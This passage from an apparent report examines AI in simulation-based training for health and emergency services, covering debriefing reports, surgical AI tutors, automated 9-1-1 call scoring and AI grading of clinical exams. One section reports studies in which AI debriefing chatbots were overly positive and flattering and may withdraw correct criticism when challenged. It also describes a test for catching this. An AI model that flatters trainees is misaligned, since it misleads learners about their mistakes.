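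Centres have to keep assessment recordings longer. Under the University of Houston's *Video Recording and Retention* (2024), staff may destroy them one year after a student graduates or is dismissed, which gives a dismissed student time to appeal. Pacific Lutheran University (2022) deletes a cohort's videos after graduation, so any later dispute would have to be settled without them. Neither period suits every programme, so centres should base theirs on their own appeal deadline, subject to any legal minimum, and stop routine deletion as soon as someone complains.

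The Arizona, Houston, Tennessee and George Washington policies cover video, audio or photographs, but none mentions AI suggestions, model versions or body signals. A centre could follow such a policy, keep a session's video for years, and still lose the log needed to explain it because its vendor deleted it.

Of the 14 students interviewed by Jin and colleagues, 13 accepted that other teachers could see the data, but only three thought university administrators needed access. Several feared that a future employer might see a poor performance. George Washington University limits access to the instructors involved in the session and logs every release. Tennessee's looser policy allows release whenever the executive director thinks it appropriate after consulting the lead instructor. When an ambulance service trains its own staff, the employer may run the centre, so the rule should explicitly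 bar line managers from seeing practice recordings.

Under Arizona's policy, educational recordings "may not be used punitively". Such a promise encourages trainees to take risks, but they should be told in advance of any exceptions, such as a deliberate assault on an actor. *Cardiorespiratory Monitoring during Neonatal Resuscitation for Direct Feedback and Audit* suggests removing identities from recordings of real care to prevent their use in legal proceedings. Removing identities offers little protection in a four-person exercise, since colleagues would recognise B's voice or know who treated casualty 7.

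No centre can promise that a court will never see a recording. Every US state protects some medical peer review records, according to *Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* (2025), a post on the legal blog Presnell on Privileges. But this protection is for healthcare providers' reviews of their own work, and a student's exercise may not qualify. Even hospitals' review records are not always protected. The American Medical Association's *Why peer review confidentiality is critical, must be protected* describes a Pennsylvania ruling that protected slides from case-review conferences but not emails written for a safety review. A US centre that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant recordings, even if its own policy says to delete them.

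### Recording and the willingness to make mistakes

Trainees often dislike being recorded. *The benefits and boundaries of psychological safety in simulation-based education*, a review of 13 studies, lists being videotaped and making mistakes in front of others among the things that make students feel unsafe. *Psychological Harm in High‐Fidelity Simulation* warns that learners who feel evaluated may avoid risks or hide their uncertainty. If a trainee hides doubt because of the camera, the instructor loses the information she most needs in order to help.

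More reassuringly, students in the first year of the nursing project rated their comfort with the sensors at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and some who were nervous at first forgot about the sensors once the simulation began. However, 43% of the class had not consented to take part, and those students may well have been the most uncomfortable.

The closest experiment comes from teacher training. In *The camera's double-edged sword* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 66 student teachers gave an online lesson with their camera either on or off. Average stress was 3.40 out of 5 with the camera on and 2.10 with it off. Experts also rated the camera-on lessons higher, but being able to see the teacher may have affected their ratings. Both groups knew that their lessons were being recorded for evaluation, so the experiment tested the effect of being visible, not of being recorded.

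Being filmed can also change how people behave. In *Video-based on-ward supervision for final year medical students*, some students said they took more care on camera, while others became less communicative. One added comments for the camera that were of no interest to the patient. A recording is therefore better evidence of what someone did during an exam than of how they usually work.

Centres can reduce the pressure by running some practice sessions without cameras or body sensors. The log can still record the AI's proposals and the instructor's decisions without naming the trainees.

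## Using AI feedback and reports in debriefing

The AI's report on the bus exercise overstated the time trainee B took to open casualty 7's airway. If the instructor had repeated that figure in the debriefing, B would have tried to correct a fault that B did not have. But AI reports can also include details that nobody in the room noticed, and few instructors can accurately remember twenty minutes of a noisy exercise. The instructor has to use those details without passing on the report's mistakes.

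### Four kinds of AI debriefing

Stocks and colleagues distinguish the tools by how the AI deals with performance data, instructors and trainees.

| Kind | What the AI does | What the expert still does |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-based tutor | Compares simulator measurements, such as force and instrument movement, with a standard and gives the trainee feedback | Approves the standard beforehand and follows up trainees who fall behind |
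| Report for the instructor | Turns a transcript or recording into a summary, themes and suggested questions | Checks the report, chooses the topics and leads the discussion |
| Chatbot that debriefs alone | Asks the trainee questions and comments on the answers | Writes the chatbot's instructions or marking guide beforehand |
| Combined system | Joins fixed rules, measurements and a language model in one product | Depends on who receives the output |

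Metric-based tutors have some of the strongest evidence behind them, mostly from surgical skills training. They can detect when a trainee presses too hard, which an onlooker may not see, but they are poorly suited to judging how the trainee spoke to a frightened relative.

Combined systems are the hardest to classify. In an example from Stocks and colleagues, software analyses a simulation on a hospital ward and finds a weakness in how staff prescribe through the electronic record. Facilitators present the finding to the team, who explain the problem and suggest solutions. The facilitators keep most of their role, but they would lose it if the software sent its findings straight to the staff. A report written for an instructor also becomes AI-only debriefing if a busy centre emails it to trainees without anyone reading it first.

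### What the studies cover

Alnazawi and Almarhabi's June 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, found only seven studies. Most were small and took place at one institution, and they mainly measured whether the technology worked and whether people found it useful. Stocks and colleagues discuss several relevant studies that the review missed, but the wider literature is also at an early stage.

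One of the seven studies used software to analyse how 30 trauma teams communicated before and after a debriefing. Several behaviours improved, such as saying findings aloud, but the software was used to measure the improvement, so the study is evidence for debriefing and not for AI. In another study, 52 nursing students reflected with a conversational AI after a screen-based simulation. The time they spent on it did not correlate significantly with their grades, and students who covered more of the intended kinds of reflection spent less time. A vendor's figures on how long trainees talk to a chatbot are therefore weak evidence of learning.

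Better evidence that performance data can help comes from a trial that did not depend on AI. Alnazawi and Almarhabi cite a randomised trial of simulated cardiac arrests in children, in which debriefing with data on chest compression and ventilation quality improved several of those measures but did not shorten the time to critical treatments. Debriefing with data may mainly improve what is measured, so the choice of measures is important.

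AI can also analyse the person leading the debriefing. Fifteen novice instructors in one study talked for an average of 56% of the debriefing, and those who talked more rated their own debriefing lower. Measuring talking time is a modest use of AI, but it would give many instructors something useful to work on. Judging the quality of a debriefing is harder. In *Comparing AI-Driven Meta-Debriefing Against Clinical Human Experts in Simulation*, Cheng, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) found that language models gave lower scores than human experts for the debriefer's approach and engagement of learners. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to recognise emotional nuance. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they can differ substantially between raters, as *Use of Large Language Models for Structured Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis* points out.

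### What reports get right and wrong

The most detailed study of reports for instructors is *Generative AI in simulation debriefings* (Tscholl, Ebensperger and colleagues, 2026), from the University Hospital Zurich. The team recorded anaesthesia staff through lapel microphones during simulated airway emergencies. Two AI tools built on the same language model sorted the transcripts into ten categories of teamwork and illustrated each with quotations, taking less than two minutes per scenario. Four simulation experts then commented on 26 reports from nine scenarios.

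The experts liked the quotations, some of which they had missed while watching. They also found several kinds of error:

- The software confused speakers, particularly when facilitators gave information over a loudspeaker. A report could therefore credit the team with something the facilitator had told them.
- It drew general conclusions from thin evidence. One expert thought that two remarks listed under "mutual trust" were strongly out of context.
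- It chose poor examples. An expert had heard a structured airway-to-exposure check during a scenario, but the report illustrated structured communication with other remarks.
- It left out tone and body language, including the calm voice that had helped people feel safe.
- It did not point out what was missing, such as a failure to repeat back an instruction.

The confident wording made these errors harder to spot. One trainee said that people show uncertainty, while "a computer appears more confident". The experts asked for speaker labels and timestamps, which would help an instructor find the relevant moment.

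The study did not calculate an error rate, so instructors can't use it to judge how many findings to distrust. The four experts were also among the study's authors. Trainees never saw the reports, so the study does not show whether using them would have improved the debriefing.

Checking a report also takes work. In a pilot by Hong and colleagues, described by Stocks and colleagues, facilitators found that a language model's output helped them target the learning goals, but they reported a moderate mental load from using it. Someone has to handle the transcript, the prompt and the software, then decide whether the output is right, while trainees wait. In a study of a dashboard called TeamVision, most participants reported better-structured debriefings, though some noticed that the display did not match what they had seen.

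Preparing the debriefing during the exercise is one way to reduce this work. *Generative AI Support for Faculty During Live Simulation* describes an assistant that answers instructors' clinical questions from approved sources and then drafts an outline for the debriefing. An instructor who is also approving stressors may have little attention left for the assistant, so it would be better for a second staff member to use it.

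### Written feedback for fire commanders

There is less evidence from emergency services, but an Estonian study shows how the AI's input affects its feedback. Estonian assessors rate fire incident commanders on 72 criteria after a virtual exercise, then write feedback straight away. *The Future of Crisis Response Training* (Kasepalu, Polikarpus and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the written feedback from a simulated school fire: the assessor's own text, text AI wrote from the scores alone, and the assessor's text revised by AI. Two experts rated the versions without knowing who or what had written them.

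Both experts rated the revised text significantly higher than the AI's own. Only one rated it higher than the assessor's original, and the other saw no significant difference. The scores alone probably gave the AI too little information, since a low mark for communication does not show which radio message went wrong.

The researchers then gave the AI a transcript of one staged assessment, including the assessors' discussion with the commander. An expert rated the quality of the AI's feedback at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for a human assessor's. The gap was wider for learning potential, at 3.78 for the AI and 4.50 for the human. These scores somewhat overstate the AI's ability, because the transcript contained the assessors' views and the AI was partly writing up their judgement. Writing up that judgement could still be a good use for the AI, since an assessor who has just discussed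 the case with the commander may welcome a draft that organises the discussion.

### The Montreal surgical trials

The best experiments on AI feedback come from a neurosurgical simulation centre at McGill University in Montreal. Medical students there remove a virtual brain tumour with two instruments that let them feel resistance. An aspirator sucks out the tumour, and bipolar forceps hold tissue and seal bleeding vessels. The main outcome is usually an expertise score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), which an AI system calculates five times a second from the students' movements and the state of the operation.

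In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 students to an AI tutor (23), a remote instructor (24) or no feedback (23). Each student did five practice operations, with five minutes for feedback between them, and then a longer, more realistic one. The AI tutor taught four measures in two stages. Students first had to reach an expert level on bleeding and forceps force, and then worked on keeping the instruments close together and moving the forceps smoothly. The instructors, two senior neurosurgery residents, watched on a screen and followed a debriefing script without seeing the AI's measures.

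At the end of practice, the average expertise score was 0.14 with the AI tutor, −0.62 with an instructor and −0.56 without feedback. In the realistic operation, the AI group scored 0.53 higher than the instructor group. But when experts rated videos of that operation without knowing which group each student was in, their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.63 for the AI group, 4.40 for the instructor group and 3.86 for students without feedback.

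The expertise score favoured the AI tutor, which taught four of the 16 measures behind it, and the experts' rating form favoured the instructors, who taught all six of its categories. The most cautious conclusion is that, on the experts' ratings, the AI tutor did about as well as remote experts while saving about 53 hours of their time. Of the 23 students who used the AI tutor, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both the tutor and human experts.

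A year later, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, looked for unintended changes in the AI group. They compared 180 measures at the start and end of practice and used 14 neurosurgeons as the expert standard. On 52 measures outside the four objectives, the AI group changed significantly and the group without feedback did not.

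Students with the AI tutor did less damage to healthy tissue and reached the experts' standard on this measure. However, they moved their dominant hand more slowly and removed the tumour at a lower rate than the students without feedback, who had become faster through practice alone. This left the students with the AI tutor further from the experts on both measures.

Some of the 52 changes may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for testing so many measures. At the usual 5% threshold, 180 tests would produce about nine significant results even if nothing had changed. Slower work is also not clearly a fault in a beginner. The experts who watched the videos rated the AI group's economy of movement higher than that of students without feedback, despite the lower speed. Still, the slowdown was unintended, so an instructor who uses a metric-based tutor should regularly check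 something it doesn't teach, such as the time taken.

The centre then built an AI tutor that speaks during the operation. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* reports a trial with 97 trainees, of whom 33 had the AI tutor, 32 had an expert beside them and 32 had no feedback during the operation. The AI group's composite performance score was 0.33 higher than the expert group's. Blinded experts again saw little difference between the two groups, rating them 4.30 and 4.11.

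**An expert who uses the AI's data.** These trials had set the AI against the expert. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of the surgical studies, separates this substitution from a second model, in which the expert uses the AI's data to teach. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested the second model with 88 students, of whom they analysed 87. The AI detected errors in the same way for everyone, namely when a measure stayed more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. Only the delivery differed:

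- Thirty students heard the AI's own spoken instruction.
- Twenty-nine heard a neurosurgery resident repeat the AI's exact words.
- Twenty-eight heard a resident respond to the AI's alert in his own words.

The AI had only six instructions, all listed in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025). One was "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance." This is true but does not tell a beginner how to control the bleeding, which a resident watching the operation can explain.

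In the realistic operation, which students did without feedback, the average expertise scores were −0.35 for those who had trained with the AI, −0.32 for those who had trained with the resident who repeated the AI's words, and −0.14 for those who had trained with the resident who used his own. This last group scored 0.20 higher than the AI group (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34) and also had lower scores for the risk of bleeding and injury. After a single 90-minute session, all three averages were still on the novice side of the scale.

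This result is more convincing because the score came from the same AI system as the tutor. Any advantage from that should have gone to the group taught by the AI, yet the students with a human teacher did better. Davidovic and colleagues also found that the personalised group did better on the simulator's measurements, keeping their instruments closer together and using less force with the aspirator than the AI group. They also needed fewer corrections as they practised, receiving about 50% more instructions in the second attempt than in the third.

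One resident taught the trial's entire personalised group, so the group's results may simply reflect his teaching skill. No group had an expert without the AI's data, so the trial can't show how much the data helped him. The earlier real-time trial did include such a group, which did worse than the AI group, but that trial had different instructors and students. In the final practice attempt, which students also did without feedback, the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

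It is also unclear whether a human voice helps by itself. In *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary on the trial, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) write that students who heard a resident repeat the AI's words outperformed the AI group in the fifth practice attempt and the realistic operation. This is correct for the practice attempt, but the two groups scored almost the same in the realistic operation (−0.32 and −0.35). The benefit that carried over to the operation seems to have come from the resident's freedom to say something more useful than the AI's words.

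This evidence is indirect for debriefing because trainees in the 2025 trial received all their feedback during the operation. The trial supports having an expert interpret the AI's measurements for the trainee, but it did not test a discussion afterwards of what happened and why.

### Chatbots that flatter

A debriefing has to bring up mistakes, and chatbots may tend not to. Stocks and colleagues cite two studies by Evangelou and colleagues, both on counselling training, in which AI debriefers tended to be too positive and sometimes flattering. Learners often remained critical of themselves anyway, which helps when they suspect that something went wrong. But someone else has to point out a mistake they didn't notice, such as giving the wrong dose.

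Trainees' satisfaction is unlikely to reveal this problem. In Giglio and colleagues' trial, students with the personalised teacher performed better than the AI group, even though they reported more frustration and related emotions and found the task more mentally demanding. This doesn't show that the frustration helped, only that the more comfortable lesson was less effective. Pugh and colleagues argue that some difficulty makes learning last and that flattering language models may remove it.

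Before trainees use a chatbot, a centre's staff can test it by giving it transcripts that each contain one serious mistake, telling it that the session went well, and counting how often it raises the mistake. They should repeat the test with a tester who disagrees whenever the chatbot raises the mistake, because a chatbot that withdraws a correct criticism after one objection will be little use to an overconfident trainee.

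### How to check and use a report

No study has tested a complete procedure for using AI reports, but the errors found so far suggest a sensible order of work.

Before opening the AI report, the instructor should write down two or three points she wants to discuss. This takes a minute and keeps the discussion from being based entirely on the report. It also helps her notice what the report leaves out.

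She then checks the report against the recording. She rarely has time to check everything. A report with ten categories and two quotations in each has 20 items, which would take ten minutes to check at 30 seconds each, while trainees wait for a debriefing that should last 20 to 30 minutes. She can limit the check to the findings she intends to raise and any criticism of a named trainee. She should leave unchecked findings out of the debriefing, and trainees should not receive the full report until someone has checked it.

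For the bus exercise, part of an invented report might lead to these decisions.

| Finding in the report | What the recording shows | What the instructor does |
|---|---|---|
| B took 44 seconds to open casualty 7's airway | B took 25 seconds after breathing stopped | Corrects the time and tells B |
| D asked for an update on the number of casualties | The instructor asked, playing the dispatcher on the radio | Deletes the finding |
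| The team communicated well | Both supporting quotations come from the first three minutes | Asks how communication changed later |
| C reassured a distressed relative | C's words were kind, but C was walking away | Plays the clip and asks C what the relative might have felt |

Next she chooses which findings to raise, since not every accurate finding deserves time. If the learning goal was to reassess casualties whose condition changes, she discusses B and casualty 7 before the count of how often each person spoke. Trainees' own concerns may also take priority over anything on her list. If C is upset about the argument with the actor, it is better to start there than with a chart of triage times.

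The instructor should tell trainees which material came from AI, what data the AI used and what she has checked. One or two sentences are enough, such as "The software timed your triage decisions. I checked the times we'll discuss and corrected one of them." Trainees then know they may question a figure, and they can do so without seeming to accuse the instructor. She should present an unconfirmed finding as a question or leave it out.

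### Discussing what the AI changed

The discussion should also cover the AI's interventions, because trainees may otherwise draw the wrong lesson from them. A software fault made Casualty 7 stop breathing shortly after B had examined him. Without an explanation, B could easily conclude, wrongly, that the examination caused the problem or that there was an early sign to see, and might treat the next real patient differently.

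The instructor can start by asking what B thought was happening, before revealing the cause. The answer shows how B reasoned under pressure, which is worth discussing whatever triggered the event. She can then explain that the AI proposed the change, that a sensor had lost contact, and that she accepted the proposal within three seconds. Admitting this in front of trainees may be uncomfortable, but her example will probably make it easier for them to examine their own decisions.

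Trainees should also be able to say whether the change was useful or fair. B may say that the casualty's collapse was good practice, or that it came when B was already overwhelmed. The other trainees can add what they saw. If several trainees thought the collapse made no medical sense, the instructor should tell whoever approved the scenario.

B's body signals need more care. Colleagues can discuss casualty 7 without seeing a graph of B's heart rate, which B may not want to share. The instructor can offer to go through the data with B alone. If B wants to talk about freezing, B's own account is more informative than the software's incorrect estimate.

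Afterwards, she should correct the report so that the wrong time doesn't reappear in B's next training plan.

### When no instructor is available

Many trainees practise without an instructor, and without AI they may get no debriefing at all. Katz, Jordan and colleagues describe this problem among American paramedic students in *Debriefings on Prehospital Care Scenarios in MedDbriefer*. Instructors are scarce, and many also work as clinicians. Students who practise with each other often can't explain what their partner did wrong, and they sometimes make up unrealistic findings for the patient.

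Their software, MedDbriefer, runs on a tablet. One student leads the treatment of a manikin, a doll or a friend and says each action aloud. Another student ticks off the actions, and the tablet supplies the patient's findings and prompts for missing details, such as how fast to ventilate. After the scenario, the software analyses the list in three stages:

1. It matches the actions to the assessment steps and treatments that experts have specified for the case, including acceptable alternatives.
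2. It applies rules about timing and order, such as clearing a child's airway before ventilating.
3. It organises the results into a debriefing, using feedback written mostly by a physician.

The software can give students more specific feedback than most of their fellow students could. In a scenario about a four-year-old who nearly drowned, it flagged a student's ventilation rate of 10 to 12 breaths a minute as too slow and gave 20 as the correct rate. It also flagged that the student had not checked for major bleeding and had taken the pulse late.

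Experts contributed to this arrangement in advance. The developers analysed over 100 hours of taught sessions to learn which errors students make and how instructors respond. Even so, a field trial exposed a faulty rule, which required students to finish the first survey of the patient, and deal with every threat to life, before starting a detailed examination. Paramedics often need to examine the head, neck or chest to find and treat a breathing problem, so students received criticism for doing the right thing. The developers corrected the rule, but a student practising alone would have had no way of knowing it was wrong.

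The case for AI-only debriefing is strongest for this kind of practice. Nova Scotia Health warns that simulation without debriefing can harm participants, and quotes a 2021 professional standard that allows a competent "person(s) or system" to provide the debriefing. In the 2022 Montreal trial, students with the AI tutor had much higher expertise scores than students who reflected alone. Automated feedback is also available at any hour and for repeated attempts, and some trainees may feel less anxious without an instructor watching.

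Feedback on technique covers only part of a debriefing. MedDbriefer relies on another student to tick off each action, so it counts an action as missed if that student forgets to tick it. A trainee who says "I would insert the tube" has also not shown that they can do it. A chatbot may fail to detect that a trainee has gone quiet after a simulated death. It may also flatter the trainee, and nobody else is in the conversation to correct its mistakes. The trial that Katz and colleagues had under way compared two styles of automated debriefing, so it could not show whether either is as good as debriefing by an instructor.

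Each argument is right for a different kind of session. For routine, formative practice with clear right answers, AI-only debriefing is better than none if experts have written or tested its rules. For team conflict, distressing cases or anything that counts towards a qualification, a centre without an instructor should postpone the session. Stocks and colleagues also recommend a clear route from the AI to a human facilitator when its output is uncertain or may mislead. In practice, trainees need a named person to contact and a button that marks a comment as wrong. An instructor should read the marked comments every week, along with a few randomly chosen sessions, because trainees may not recognise bad advice.

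## Deciding whether a trainee is competent

An instructor can correct a wrong comment about a practice session at the next one, but a trainee certified by mistake goes on to treat patients or answer emergency calls, often unsupervised. Wrongly refusing to certify a trainee can end their career. Educators describe this kind of decision as entrustment, meaning how far to trust a trainee with a task and how much supervision to keep.

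A supervisor who lets a trainee insert one breathing tube, while standing beside her, makes an ad hoc entrustment. A summative entrustment decides how much supervision she will need from now on. *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* compares a committee's record of a summative decision to words that perform an act. An error in that record gives a trainee authority she shouldn't have, whereas an error in a practice report misdescribes a past session.

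### Who decides

In medicine, several people usually share the decision. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* compares summative entrustment to a licence for a single activity, which a team typically grants based on many observations. Taiwan's ear, nose and throat programmes work this way. *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* covers 3,504 committee decisions, one for each of 292 residents on each of 12 activities.

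US residency programmes have clinical competency committees, groups of teachers who review each resident's evaluations and advise the programme director. According to ACGME's *Clinical Competency Committee Guidebook* (2015), the director makes the final evaluation and entrustment decisions. Medical students mostly take objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs) instead, going from room to room to treat staged patients while examiners score them.

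Emergency services divide the decision differently. An American paramedic usually needs her school to confirm that she is competent, a certifying body to pass her and a state to license her. Her employer then decides when she can work without a senior colleague. Firefighters demonstrate skills to evaluators from a certifying agency. A 9-1-1 centre generally decides for itself when a trainee may take calls alone, relying on the training officers who sat beside her.

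An AI score can be useful evidence for any of these people, but it covers only part of what they have to decide. *Passing is not entrusting*, a paper on intensive care certification, adds the ability to recognise when an AI recommendation doesn't fit the patient and to depart from it, a skill that few exams test.

### How Nashville scores a call

The most detailed account of automated scoring in an emergency service comes from the Nashville call centre that helped build Sim911 and PACE. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* reports that the centre's training system grew in six months from a pilot on 18 workstations to 190 users and 1,120 sessions.

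The developers first tried giving a language model the whole transcript and the relevant manuals. One model, Llama 3.2, assessed 78% of calls correctly when the prompt was 1,800 tokens (word fragments) long, but 42% when it grew to 3,000. They then switched to the 1,651 formal rules described earlier, which are written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. The language model gives yes-or-no answers, and ordinary code combines them.

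*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring method. The software first works out which services the call needs, what kind of incident it is and whether anyone's life is in immediate danger, then drops the rules that don't apply. For example, the call-taker should tell the caller not to raise a limb bitten by a snake, but to raise one bitten by another animal. It then checks the remaining rules and fills in the centre's usual assessment form with "yes", "no", "refused" or "not applicable". If the model's stated confidence in an answer is below 70%, a person reviews it. In the training system, quality-assurance staff also validate the results before trainers use them.

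The rule about asking for the address within the first three turns looks like this:

DETECT(ω_a^[0,3], "ask address")

Here ω_a is the list of everything the call-taker said, in order, and [0,3] keeps only the first three turns. DETECT is true if the language model finds a request for the address in any of them. Suppose a caller reports that a man has collapsed. The trainee passes if she asks what happened, then whether he is breathing, and then where they are. If she also asks his age before the location, the request comes in her fourth turn and she fails.

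Splitting the work this way helps a reviewer find the cause of a wrong score. If the trainee asked "Are you still at the house?" and the model didn't count it as asking for the address, the error is in the model's answer. If the caller's first words were "There's a fire at 123 Main Street", the trainee may sensibly have gone straight to confirming the address. Applying the rule literally would then mark her wrong, even though the model answered its question correctly.

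The full address check also requires the caller to give a valid address and the call-taker to verify it, then confirm it again before the call ends. The software looks up addresses with an online map service. It is set to count the map test as passed if it can't extract an address from the text. It is also set to accept two addresses as matching if they are close together, so a trainee who reads back the wrong house number on the right street might pass.

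### How accurate the scores are

*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* reports 94.3% to 95.9% agreement with experts on 1,244 real calls, compared with 87.8% for the best language model alone. Chen and colleagues' original results show that these figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of a checker's findings that are correct with the share of all true findings that it catches.

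| Checker | Address, name and phone | Checks that depend on the incident | Whole form correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with manuals and worked examples | 88.2 | 87.8 | 58.9 |
| OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model | 88.2 | 89.8 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o within the formal rules | 95.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The rules' main advantage shows in the last column, where a form counts as correct only if every entry is right. But the rules don't make up for a weak model. When Llama 3.2 answered the yes-or-no questions, the whole-form score was only 58.8, which is another reason to repeat tests after changing the model. These models are now old, so a current model working alone might do much better than o1 did.

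Working professionals had handled the 1,244 calls and rarely made mistakes, so the calls were a poor test of whether the software catches a beginner's errors. Chen and colleagues addressed this with 13,200 simulated calls, in which scripted call-takers knew 25%, 50% or 75% of the required actions. The scores stayed between 94.0 and 95.6, which suggests the software can detect actions a trainee leaves out entirely. Real trainees also complete some actions only partly, such as repeating an address without checking the spelling. The simulation didn't test those cases because its scripts either included an action or omitted it.

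### What 95% means for one trainee

Suppose an exam call has 40 requirements, the software judges each correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. On average, it misjudges two requirements per trainee. Only 13% of trainees (0.95⁴⁰) receive a form with no errors, and 14% receive one with four or more.

If the pass mark is 36, the chance of passing depends on how many requirements the trainee really met:

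| Requirements really met | Correct verdict | Chance that the software passes her |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pass | 95% |
| 38 | Pass | 72% |
| 36 | Pass | 22% |
| 35 | Fail | 4% |

Most of the wrong verdicts are fails, even though the software is equally likely to mark a met requirement as unmet or an unmet one as met. A trainee who met 36 of the 40 requirements has 36 chances to lose a mark wrongly and only four to gain one. A centre could lower the pass mark to compensate, but then more weak trainees would pass.

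Errors may not be independent. GPT-4o's whole-form score within the rules was almost as high as its scores on single checks, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in a few calls. That could happen if the software misidentified the incident type and applied the wrong rules. Most trainees would then get a correct form and a few would get a badly wrong one. A reviewer can quickly look for this problem by checking the incident type first.

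### Why correct items can add up to a wrong verdict

Perfect agreement on all 40 requirements would not show that the pass or fail decision was right, because the experts who filled in the comparison forms can be wrong. Chen and colleagues found cases where the software flagged departures from protocol that human reviewers had missed. A rule may also be badly written, like the one that penalises a trainee whose caller gives the address first.

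A form that only counts missed requirements penalises a trainee equally for forgetting to ask for a vehicle's colour and for forgetting to give instructions for chest compressions. Experts should therefore decide beforehand which omissions fail a trainee regardless of her total score.

One call is also a small sample of the work, and the decision depends on how well the trainee will handle future calls. The best evidence would show whether trainees with high scores go on to handle real calls well. The Nashville researchers leave certification progress and live-call quality to future studies.

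Trainees' approval can't fill that gap, even though 25 of 27 participants in a blinded comparison by Chen and colleagues preferred the software's feedback to feedback from quality-assurance staff.

### AI scores in clinical examinations

Studies of objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs) show that AI is much better at checking whether a student asked something than at judging how well the student asked it. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT and Gemini each checked 55 history-taking items. Both had a kappa of 0.89 with the human reviewer, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered only 12 interviews. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* cites a larger study of notes written by 168 medical students. In that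 study, an early ChatGPT model scored 1% of items incorrectly, compared with 7.2% for the actors who had played the patients.

Agreement between AI and human scores also depends on the type of station. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.41 (1 means identical scores) at 14 stations, but 0.85 at stations where students talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. Good agreement at one station is therefore weak evidence of good agreement at another.

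In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 92 medical students in Beijing interviewed a voice-based AI patient. An AI and one of ten faculty members scored each student out of 100. Agreement between the AI and faculty scores, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.54 for gathering information, 0.29 for communication and 0.51 for the total. For the total, 95% of faculty scores would fall between about 5 points below the AI's and 7.5 above, so a student with 88 from the AI could plausibly get anything from 83 to 95 from a teacher.

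Some of that disagreement comes from the teachers. After accounting for the AI score and the case, differences in how strictly teachers scored explained 37% of the remaining variation in their total scores and 52% in their communication scores. The students' scores were also tightly bunched, which lowers an ICC. Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC would be about 0.72 in a more varied group, but they still advise against using the AI alone for high-stakes decisions.

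Their figures suggest that the AI was relatively harsh on weaker students, although they describe it as relatively generous. The AI's lowest score was 77, compared with 84 for faculty, and faculty scores exceeded the AI's by less as performance improved. The direction of the bias determines which results most need checking, so a school should measure it on its own weakest candidates.

AI can grade more leniently than human assessors with one model and more harshly with another. At Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, compared ChatGPT-4 with physicians on 11 students' interviews and notes. ChatGPT-4's median total was 30 out of 36 and the physicians' was 24, though only the physicians had also watched video. Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between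 Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, gave newer models and two educators the same 40 transcripts. The models were harsher than the educators, who gave an average of 5.18 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 4.09 from Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.68 from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

That gap matters for entrustment because, in several parts of the scoring guide, 5 means that the trainee can work without direct supervision and 4 means that she can't. On average, the educators' scores would have let these residents work without direct supervision, and both models' scores would not have. The researchers didn't give the models scored examples to show what the educators meant by a 5, and doing so might have closed much of the gap. Adding a fixed number of points to every AI score would not solve the problem, because the ICCs of 0.04 and 0.22 are too low.

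### When the examiner is wrong

Most of these studies treat the human score as the correct one. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) used a better standard, manikin sensors that measured the chest compressions of 110 laypeople. Certified instructors watching in person passed between 52% and 75% of the performances that the sensors recorded as inadequate, depending on the measure. GPT-4o, working from video, failed roughly 60% of adequate performances on compression depth and on chest recoil.

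GPT-4o made errors because it received too few still frames. Park and colleagues estimate that it received one or two per second, while a rescuer compresses the chest about twice per second, so it could easily miss the deepest point of every compression. They propose using AI as a second assessor to counter instructors' leniency. A centre with a sensor-equipped manikin should use the sensors to assess compressions, and leave the instructor and the AI to judge what sensors can't detect, such as whether the trainee called for help.

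Examiners also have to agree on the pass mark. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten teachers estimated how a barely competent student would do on each question of a written exam. Their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%. A student with the average score of 74.6% would have failed by three of the ten teachers' standards. Five AI models produced pass marks between 66% and 72%, but this narrower range doesn't show that they were right, since the models may have learned from similar material. With a pass mark this uncertain, a candidate one point below it deserves a closer look, whoever did the scoring.

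### Which results a person should confirm

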